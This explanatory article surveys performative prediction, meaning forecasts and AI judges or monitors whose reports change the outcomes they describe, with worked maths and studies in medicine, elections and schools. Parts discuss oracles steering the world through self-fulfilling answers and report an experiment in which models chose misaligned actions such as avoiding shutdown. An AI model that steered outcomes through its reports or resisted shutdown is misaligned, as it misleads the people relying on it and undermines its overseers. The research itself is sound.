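# How AI Predictors, Judges and Monitors Influence What They Report On

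## How a report can change what it reports on

Many AI systems forecast events such as loan defaults and election results, grade other models' answers, or watch software agents for dangerous actions. People and machines act on these outputs, and their actions can change what the outputs describe. Researchers call a report performative if it changes the probability of what it reports on. The word comes from the philosopher John Austin, who used it in *How to Do Things with Words* for utterances that themselves perform an act, such as a wedding vow. Economists and sociologists worried about this effect in public forecasts long before machine learning researchers began studying it.

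A newspaper might publish an AI system's forecast of whether a certain bank will suffer a run, a rush of depositors to take their money out. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses this as a running example. The report is the forecast, a probability such as 70%. The higher the probability, the more readers with accounts at the bank withdraw their money. The outcome is whether the bank suffers a run, and someone scores the forecast against it. The last step is selection, in which the newspaper keeps a forecaster with good scores and drops one with bad scores, or its engineers adjust the system toward reports that would have scored better. The system that results then makes the next report.

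The first three links (report, reaction, outcome) are enough to give a system influence. A random number generator would influence the bank if the newspaper printed its numbers and depositors believed them. Score and selection determine whether that influence is rewarded. If a forecaster's score depends on outcomes that its own reports helped to produce, selection may come to favour forecasters whose reports produce outcomes that score well, even though nobody at the newspaper intended it. Neither the influence nor the selection settles whether such a forecaster is also an agent, with something like an aim of its own.

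### Forecasters, reward models, judges and monitors

Four kinds of AI system fill the forecaster's place in the loop, and they differ most in who or what reads the report.

| System | What it outputs | Who or what acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | A probability or a predicted value | Depositors, traders, lenders, officials |
| Reward model | A number estimating how much people would prefer a given output | A training algorithm, which adjusts another model toward outputs with higher numbers |
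| Judge | A grade, a choice between two outputs, or a written critique | Developers deciding which model to release, or a training algorithm |
| Monitor | A flag or a suspicion score for an output or an action | A human reviewer, or software that blocks the action |

Developers train a reward model on people's choices between outputs, then use its scores to train a second model, called the policy. Each score changes the answers the policy writes later, which the reward model will also grade, but not the answer being scored, which is already written. The bank forecast, by contrast, affects the same event it describes. If software stops every action that a monitor flags, nobody sees whether those actions would have done harm, so the accuracy of the flags is hard to measure.

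The older definitions, which philosophers wrote with human readers in mind, do not cover all of these cases. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) requires that agents come to believe a prediction and change their behaviour because of its content. Depositors fit that description. A training algorithm that makes highly scored outputs more frequent has no beliefs about whether the scores are right, but it reacts to them more reliably than depositors do to predictions. For AI systems, the broader test of whether the report changed the probability is more useful.

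### The oracle proposal

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system meant only to answer questions. A system that acts, by moving money or running code, can do damage before anyone has looked at what it is doing, whereas a person can check an oracle's answer, ignore it or ask again before acting on it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an oracle as a system that makes forecasts without autonomously pursuing goals, which could make it safer and still useful for many purposes.

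People consult an oracle to help them decide something, so an answer is useful only if it can influence them, and it can then affect the world through their actions. For example, a system that predicts share prices may influence whether people buy or sell, and so whether its predictions come true. The person acting on the answer is also less of a safeguard than they seem, because the natural way to check an oracle is to see whether its answers come true, and a self-fulfilling answer will pass that check.

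Ideally, Oesterheld and colleagues would want a very capable oracle not to consider how to influence the world. If it does, they would want it to choose good self-fulfilling answers over bad ones when good ones exist.

### Reaction functions and fixed points

A predictor announces that an event has probability p, and once p is public, the event has probability f(p). The function f, called the reaction function, summarizes everything between the report and the outcome: who reads the forecast, how much they believe it, and what they then do. If f gives the same value for every p, the report has no effect, and forecasting is the ordinary problem of finding that value.

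A fixed point is a report p that is true once announced, so that f(p) = p. Oesterheld and colleagues mostly treat f(p) as the forecaster's belief about the outcome after announcing p. A fixed point is then an honest report, because the forecaster still believes p after announcing it.

For the bank they choose the function

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper publishes a 30% chance of a run, the actual probability is about 25%, so the forecast is too high. If it publishes 70%, the probability is about 72%, so the forecast is slightly too low. Three forecasts are exactly correct: 10%, 60% and 90%, the values at which the product is zero. The same bank, with the same depositors, therefore has three correct forecasts. Over many such banks, a newspaper that always published 10% and one that always published 90% would be equally well calibrated, since runs would happen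 as often as each had forecast, but there would be nine times as many runs with the second newspaper.

Lending gives a simpler case of a report that makes its own prediction more likely to come true. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) describes a lender whose model rates some applicants as likely to default. The lender charges those applicants more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Some of them could have repaid the cheaper loan that a better rating would have given them.

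A self-defeating report makes the outcome it predicts less likely. In a stock example that Harel takes from the philosopher Roger Buck, an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and plant other crops, so the glut never arrives and the price may even rise a little. The economist's reasoning could have been faultless, and the forecast would have been right if it had been kept private.

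Even when people react against a report, some report may still be true. Suppose a traffic service announces the probability p of a jam on a certain road, and drivers avoid the road in proportion to p, so that the actual chance of a jam is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. Announcing 10% makes the chance 74%, and announcing 80% makes it 32%. Announcing 50% makes it exactly 50%, so 50% is a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues call every fixed point self-fulfilling, including this one, though in everyday speech the word suggests cases like the bank or the lender, where people go along with what they hear.

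### Proper scoring rules

The score link needs a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A forecaster who announces the list of probabilities p receives the score S(p, i) if outcome i occurs. Suppose the forecaster's real beliefs are q. The rule is proper if announcing q gives at least as high an expected score as announcing anything else, and strictly proper if every other announcement gives a lower one.

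The standard example is the quadratic score, 2pᵢ − Σⱼpⱼ², which is twice the probability given to what happened minus the sum of the squares of all the announced probabilities. A forecaster who believes that a run has a 30% chance, and says so, scores 0.02 if the run happens and 0.82 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.58. Reporting 10% or 50% instead lowers the expected score to 0.50. If qᵢ is the probability the forecaster believes and pᵢ the one announced, the expected score equals Σqᵢ² − Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)². The announcement affects only the second sum, the squared distance between the announced and believed probabilities, so the expected score is highest when the two match.

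Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is already very widely used, because its negative is the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise when they train large language models.

Both guarantees assume that q stays the same whatever the forecaster announces. In the bank example q is f(p), so changing the announcement changes both sums, and the argument for honesty no longer holds. The first sum is larger when the outcome is closer to certain.

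### From Morgenstern's doubt to the fixed-point theorem

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, described this problem in 1928. Statistics had advanced quickly in that decade, and many of his colleagues hoped to use it to predict the course of the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his reply that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that would alter the outcome and invalidate the forecast. He thought predictions about society generally had this problem, while predictions about nature did not.

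Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton gave the effect its popular name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He tells a parable set in 1932 about the Last National Bank, a sound bank whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and the bank fails. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not affect its orbit. Merton used the term only for a belief that is false at first and leads to the behaviour that makes it true. He saw that the prophet will then cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

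The requirement that the belief start out false is hard to apply to a bank with three correct forecasts, because there may be no fact about its prospects apart from what depositors think of them. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) avoids this problem by allowing the belief to be either false or arbitrary. A belief is arbitrary if a different one would have created a different reality. Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved mistake the direction of cause and think the belief followed the facts. People make this mistake when they score a performative forecast as if, like a weather forecast, it had no effect on the outcome.

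Merton showed how a false prediction could become true. Two 1954 papers gave a formal reply to Morgenstern by showing that a forecaster could publish a prediction, change people's behaviour by publishing it, and still be right. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with prices and distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election forecasts, which may win votes for the predicted winner (the bandwagon effect) or the predicted loser (the underdog effect). All three authors accepted that forecasts alter outcomes, but they proved that a correct public prediction still exists if the predicted quantity has an upper and a lower limit and the outcome varies continuously, without jumps, with the published prediction.

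For a single quantity between 0 and 1, the proof fits in a drawing, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reproduce. The drawing is a square with the announced value along the bottom and the resulting value up the side. The diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right contains every point at which the two values are equal. The curve of f starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because the curve is unbroken and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal at some point, and there the announced value equals the result. For several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead.

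The logic is sound, so critics have questioned the assumptions. Harel collects cases in which continuity fails. In a town of ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can take only eleven values. Newspapers round their figures, and shoppers who would pay $39.99 balk at $40. The voter example matters less when the forecast is a probability, because a candidate's chance of winning can take any value even though the vote count cannot. Rounding causes little error unless readers react very strongly to small changes in the forecast. Cut-offs are a more serious problem. Suppose regulators guarantee all deposits whenever the newspaper puts the chance of a bank run at 50% or more, and the guarantee cuts that chance to 10%. At any lower forecast, nervous depositors bring it to 70%. Every forecast below 50% is then too low and every forecast of 50% or more is too high, so no forecast is correct.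 Software that blocks an action or releases a model at a threshold score has the same kind of cut-off.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when there is uncertainty about the economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Even when a fixed point exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Computing it requires knowing f, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters may never learn this. Engineers who keep retraining a predictor on the results of its own deployment, however, can sometimes reach a fixed point without knowing f. In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after each error.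 "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a jam, while "trackers" do the same as others, as depositors do in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people will believe it. When everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where no correct private one is. In this model, the main obstacle for a forecaster of bank runs is therefore getting depositors to believe the forecast.

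## Measured effects of predictions on outcomes

A bank gets only one published forecast at a time, so nobody can see what its depositors would have done after reading a different one. To measure a reaction function, researchers have to compare similar cases that received different forecasts, or estimate the unobserved outcome some other way. They have tried this with patients, voters and school students, and more recently with language models trained on text about AI. The effects vary widely, largely because people do very different things with forecasts.

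### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

People resuscitated after their heart stops often remain in a coma. Over the following days, doctors use brain scans and recordings of the brain's electrical activity to predict whether they will wake. If the prediction is bad enough, the doctors and the family may agree to withdraw life support. Mertens and colleagues point out in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that nobody can discover a mistake in such a prognosis, because withdrawing life support almost always makes a forecast of death come true, whatever the patient's chances would have been with further treatment.

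Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, estimated how often patients may have lost a chance of recovery in this way. They used the records of 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation and were treated at a single centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 either became brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died before anyone could know whether they would have woken. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, some perhaps after less aggressive treatment.

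Groups of three or four experts, from a pool of 38, reviewed these 1,431 cases. Each expert independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | Cases where at least one expert gave this chance | Cases where every expert did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
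| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The study's main result, the 63.8% in the first row, uses the lowest threshold and the most optimistic expert's estimate in each case. The median estimate was below 1%. If the experts are right, most of these patients would have died anyway, and the prognosis determined the outcome for a minority.

Nobody can check these estimates against real outcomes, and they may be too low because the experts knew that the patients had died. The experts had also learned to read the signs of brain injury in a profession that often withdraws treatment from patients with those signs, so earlier self-fulfilling prognoses may have made them more pessimistic. The timing of the decisions also raises doubt, because half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons came within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who woke took at least 91 hours.

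The prognoses above were made by humans. *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2023) reviews the literature on prognoses made by models and identifies four ways a model can create or worsen self-fulfilling prophecies. A model trained on hospital records may treat deaths that followed the withdrawal of life support as if the injury alone had caused them. Doctors and the model may then reinforce each other, since each withdrawal prompted by the model's prediction adds a death to the records. A model can also make new mistakes by giving a poor prognosis to patients whom doctors would have kept treating. Finally, a decision to withdraw life support that was once correct can become self-fulfilling as medicine improves.

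*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates the last of these with a hypothetical model for rationing ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital does not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including those with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The machines later improve enough to save some of these transplant patients, but the hospital never finds out because none of them receive the treatment.

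### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals usually judge a prediction model by its accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can harm patients and still score well on accuracy after deployment. The paper's measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC). For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

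In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of survival and they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help.

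The numbers in the table below are invented to fit this example. The hospital now treats only patients whose forecast is above 60%.

| | Forecast of survival | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70 | 70 (still treated) |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 50% | 50 | 30 (no longer treated) |
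| All 200 patients | | 120 | 100 |
| AUC of the model | | 0.60 | 0.70 |

With only two possible forecasts, the AUC is the average of two fractions: the share of survivors who had the higher forecast and the share of the dead who had the lower one. Before deployment these are 70 out of 120 and 50 out of 80, which average 0.60. After deployment both are 70 out of 100, so the AUC is 0.70. The model's score improves although twenty more patients died, because all twenty were in the group it had already ranked lower.

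Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This definition is looser than that of a fixed point. The 50% forecast in the table is not a fixed point, since only 30% of the patients who receive it survive. A hospital that compared forecasts with survival rates would notice the gap. The obvious fix is to lower the forecast to 30%, which would make it accurate but leave the same patients untreated. If the hospital instead treated everyone with a forecast above 40%, both 50% and 30% would be fixed points for these patients, because the hospital would treat them if the forecast were 50% but not if it were 30%.

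Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration, which means that events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. In their setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then deploying it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A model that is calibrated before deployment and improves treatment must therefore be miscalibrated afterwards.

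The model may also lose accuracy by other measures. Suppose that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. Doctors use the model to find the high-risk group and give them a drug that halves their heart attacks from 40 to 20. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw the model, even though using it prevented 20 heart attacks.

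The argument rests on proofs and simulations, with no patient data. It covers the simplest case, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model sorts patients into two groups. In the simulations, some harmful models had a rising AUC even when treatment effects were not extreme. Doctors already use predictions in the way the example describes. Prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

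Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to some randomly chosen doctors or care teams, withholding it from others, and comparing outcomes for the two groups' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is less reliable because other things about the hospital may have changed at the same time.

### Win probabilities and turnout

An election forecast reaches millions of people, but each of them can do little in response beyond voting or staying at home. A race seems closer when forecasters report a candidate's expected share of the vote than when they report the candidate's chance of winning. For example, a candidate who is expected to win 55% of the vote in a two-way race, with a standard error of three points, has about a 95% chance of winning.

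In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) compared the effects of two kinds of election forecast, a candidate's chance of winning and the projected vote share. In one experiment, people who saw the chance of winning were more certain of the result than people who saw the vote share, and many confused the two figures. In another, participants played an election game for small sums of money, in which voting for their team had a cost. They voted less often when the forecast gave one side a very high chance of winning, but projected vote shares had no similar effect.

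The game shows that a probability can discourage voting when voting is only a financial choice. Real voters are also influenced by party loyalty, a sense of duty and visits from campaign workers, so the game is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in an election. The researchers also found that Americans who expected a decisive result in 2016 were less likely to report having voted, but people who care less about politics might both expect an easy win and stay home for other reasons.

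Lower turnout changes the winner only if one side loses enough votes relative to the other. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes argue that the leading candidate is likely to lose more votes, which would make a confident forecast partly self-defeating. This resembles the underdog effect that Herbert Simon described in 1954, except that the leader's supporters stay home instead of switching sides.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin schools

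A school's warning that a student may drop out is meant to be self-defeating, because teachers are supposed to respond by helping the student graduate. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012, issued such warnings statewide. It estimated each student's probability of finishing high school on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined a system's predictions for about 215,000 students in their eighth year of school. The system ranked the students well by risk. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk.

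To test whether the labels affected graduation, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compared students just above and just below the system's cut-offs. The system adds a margin of about 0.03 to each student's estimated probability of graduating and labels the student high risk if the total is below 0.785. Students close to this threshold on either side are nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates there would be the label's effect.

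Among the 1,888 students closest to the cutoff between moderate and high risk, being labeled high risk rather than moderate risk raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimated increase was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect on graduation.

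Neither result shows that the labels had no effect. A rise of 4.8 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. About 11% of the roughly 65,000 students in each year group receive the high-risk label, so an effect of that size on all of them would mean roughly 340 more graduates a year. The study would have needed about twice as many students near the line to distinguish such an effect from zero. It also compared only one label with another, so it could not measure what would have happened if schools had received no predictions.

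Early warning systems also had little effect in randomized trials elsewhere. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 trial by the US Department of Education in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. Roughly half the schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

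These results may have occurred because schools responded weakly to the predictions. About two-thirds of Wisconsin's districts regularly logged in to see them. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first but did not tell them what help to give, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. Counsellors who learn that a student is at risk may have no tutor to offer, or may have known already. Perdomo and colleagues also found that information about schools and districts alone would have identified a group of students at least as suitable for help.

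The warnings were too pessimistic. Among White students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, for example, the predicted probability of graduating was only about 35%. Most of this 45-point gap must come from faults in the model, because it is far larger than the largest label effect in the confidence interval. Without a comparison group, a forecast's error is poor evidence that the forecast influenced the outcome.

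### Text about AI as training data

Language models learn from text that includes many predictions about how AI systems will behave. If a model learns to behave as these predictions describe, they could become self-fulfilling without anyone acting on them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI.

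The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments) each. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including invented news articles, research papers and science fiction. The synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

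The researchers then gave each model questions in which an AI assistant had to choose between two actions, such as accepting shutdown or avoiding it. They had written synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and held back another 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents did not cover. The table shows the share of answers in which each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

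| Text about AI in the training data | Questions covered by the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. The other half of the hypothesis has weaker support, because documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by only six points on the questions they covered and did not change it on the others. Removing existing text about AI had a clearer effect, but the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, including technical writing and stories as well as predictions, so it is unclear which kind of text was responsible.

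All four models then went through the same post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The gap between them fell from 36 points before post-training to 25 after it. The model trained on misaligned examples had started with a slightly higher rate than the one trained on ordinary text, but ended with a lower one.

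These results come from two-option questions, and a model that picks the aligned option may still behave differently on a long task with real tools. The synthetic documents were also similar to the test. There were about 2,800 documents about aligned AI for each question they covered, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the covered and the held-out questions.

This channel differs from the others because nobody has to believe the prediction or decide to act on it. Training adjusts the model to predict the text, and when someone later asks the model to act as an AI assistant, it may draw on what it learned about how such assistants behave. A story can have the same effect as a forecast. The text affects models trained later but does not change the AI systems it was written about. The experiment used more than five billion tokens of such text, so it is not evidence that any single article would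 make a measurable difference.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems now appear to forecast elections, prices and world events about as well as the best people. In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, models give probabilities for events that have not yet happened, so they cannot have learned the answers in training. According to Epoch AI, the questions come from prediction markets and from databases of economic, financial and conflict data. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the question, but its point about the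 old baseline is fair.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids that problem by having professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot this summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition, in August.

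AI systems are less reliable on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that models did significantly worse on these in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, and that experts still think they trail the top superforecasters. The AI forecasting companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts. People often ask conditional questions when deciding what to do, so the answers most likely to affect decisions may also be the less accurate ones.

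The best-documented users of AI predictors so far are traders. Alexander's earlier essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes one founder who reported that their system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another who reported beating the stock market by 25%.

Trading on a price forecast can help make it true. Election market prices could affect outcomes less directly, because the public reads them as win probabilities like those in the turnout experiments. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) lists methods for handling feedback between deployed forecasts and their outcomes as future work.

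A company could measure how publishing forecasts affects outcomes by preparing forecasts for many similar events, publishing a random half of them, and comparing the outcomes. Accuracy scores cannot measure this effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point change in how often events happen, when they would otherwise happen half the time, the company would need about 1,600 published forecasts and as many unpublished ones, at the usual 5% significance level. A team of human experts would take years to produce that many careful forecasts, but AI forecasters could do it quickly.

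## What happens when a predictor is retrained on the world it has changed

When a deployed model starts making more errors, engineers usually collect newer data and train it again. If the model itself changed the data, the retrained model will change them again, so its training data will be out of date as soon as it is in use. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) examines when this cycle of retraining ends and which model it ends with. A similarly titled 2023 paper by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner surveys the research that followed.

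### Performative risk, stability and optimality

A reaction function describes how one published probability changes one event. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use a more general version for models that make many predictions. In their notation, θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases people would observe with that model in use, such as the incomes of loan applicants and whether they repay. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

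If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a case z, its performative risk is the average loss on the cases that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the cases it has to predict. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A performatively stable model only has to be the best one for the data it has produced, with those data held fixed, so retraining on them returns the same model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can check stability with data from the deployed model alone, but to check optimality they would have to know how the world would have responded to every other model.

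Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a single published probability and a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. An optimal report need not be a fixed point. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues demonstrate the difference between stable and optimal reports with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a lender with two equally large groups of applicants. Suppose that 70% of the riskier group would default at the ordinary interest rate, and that this share rises by one percentage point for every five points by which the lender's forecast for the group exceeds 50%. In the safer group, 30% would default at the ordinary rate, and the share falls by one point for every five points by which the group's forecast is below 50%.

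A model trained on old data forecasts 70% for the riskier group, and 74% of them then default. Retraining raises the forecast to 74%, then to 74.8%, and it settles at 75%, which is correct once the lender acts on it. The performatively optimal forecast is about 83%, although only 77% of the group would then default. Its average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable forecast of 75%. Exaggerating the forecasts pushes default rates in the two groups further from 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict, and this reduces the error by more than misstating the rates adds to it.

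### When retraining converges

In the simplest form of retraining, engineers deploy a model, wait for the world to react, and replace the model with the one that fits the new data best. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that this procedure reaches a single stable model from any starting point if

ε < γ / β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If two models differ by d, the data that result from them can differ by at most εd. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance that the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other.

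The other two quantities, γ and β, describe the loss. Strong convexity means that the loss, plotted against the parameters, is shaped like a bowl, and γ is the least amount by which it bends upward. The lowest point is the best model, and a small change in the data can move it much further in a nearly flat bowl than in a steep one. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope can change as the parameters or the data change.

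The proof tracks how one round of retraining changes the difference between two models. Models that differ by d produce data that differ by at most εd. The slopes of the loss on the two sets of data then differ by at most βεd. Because the loss is bowl-shaped with curvature γ, the retrained models differ by at most (εβ/γ)d. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round shrinks the difference. If it is one half, ten rounds bring the model more than a thousand times closer to the stable point.

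For a single probability scored by squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that the slope of the reaction function stays between −1 and 1. The traffic service with f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p meets this condition. Starting from a forecast of 10%, retraining gives 74%, 36%, 59% and 45%, approaching the correct 50%. If drivers reacted more strongly, so that f(p) = 1 − p, the forecasts would alternate between 10% and 90% forever, although 50% would still be correct. Engineers can prevent this overshooting by moving the forecast only part of the way toward the retrained value each time. Moving halfway would take the alternating forecast to 50% in one step.

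Retraining in smaller steps cannot produce a correct forecast where none exists. When regulators trigger the deposit guarantee at a forecast of 50%, full retraining alternates between forecasts of 10% and 70%. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also proved that retraining can fail if any one of their assumptions is missing. If the loss has no curvature, for example, the model can swing between opposite extremes however weak its influence.

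Stable and optimal models lie close together if the model has little influence on the data (small ε) and the loss curves sharply (large γ). The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change.

### Retraining the bank forecast

The bank example does not meet the convergence condition, because the slope of its reaction function f reaches about 1.25 between the fixed points at 10% and 60%. If the newspaper publishes the same forecast for many similar banks, then publishes the share that suffered runs as its next forecast, each new forecast is f of the previous one.

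| Rounds of retraining | Starting at 55% | Starting at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 65% |
| 5 | 45% | 72% |
| 10 | 22% | 83% |
| 15 | 10% | 89% |
| 20 | 10% | 90% |

Near a fixed point, each round of retraining multiplies the gap between the forecast and that point by the slope of f. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so gaps there shrink. At 60% it is about 1.2, so a gap of one point grows until the forecast reaches one of the other two fixed points. The 60% forecast is still performatively stable by definition, since retraining on perfect data would leave it unchanged. But a newspaper that counted runs at 100 banks would have a sampling error of about five points, and chance would soon push its forecast off 60%.

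This procedure neither favors nor penalizes runs. Each round fits the forecast to the latest outcomes, without comparing a world with a 10% run rate to one with a 90% run rate. But the starting forecast determines which of these worlds depositors end up in, and that forecast might come from an old dataset or an engineer's first guess.

Oesterheld and colleagues think that a model trained this way could be safer than one that picks among fixed points by their scores, because its predictions are honest and it does not optimize the choice for any goal, which removes a reason to steer. But whoever sets the first forecast then chooses the fixed point, probably without knowing that there is more than one. The newspaper that reaches 90% has no data showing that 10% would have been equally accurate. If it adjusted its forecast in smaller steps, it would still reach 90%, but more slowly. To discover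 the other outcome, it would have to publish a forecast below 60%, which its own records would contradict.

The starting point has this lasting effect only if the reaction to predictions is steep somewhere. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that the effect of the starting point fades geometrically if the best new prediction is a linear function of the old one plus a constant, and the linear part shrinks differences between predictions. The proof also covers worlds that keep changing for other reasons. So for a forecast like the traffic service's, an engineer's first guess hardly matters after a few rounds of retraining.

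### Strong reactions, slow reactions and several predictors

When plain retraining fails, a better search method may not find a stable model efficiently either. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once εβ/γ exceeds 1, even slightly, finding a sufficiently precise approximation to a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone, and computer scientists doubt that any efficient method can always find one. The result holds even for squared error and for data that shift linearly with the parameters, but it concerns the worst case and models with many parameters. If the newspaper forecasts a single probability and f is continuous, it could find a fixed point with a few trial forecasts, halving the search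 range each time.

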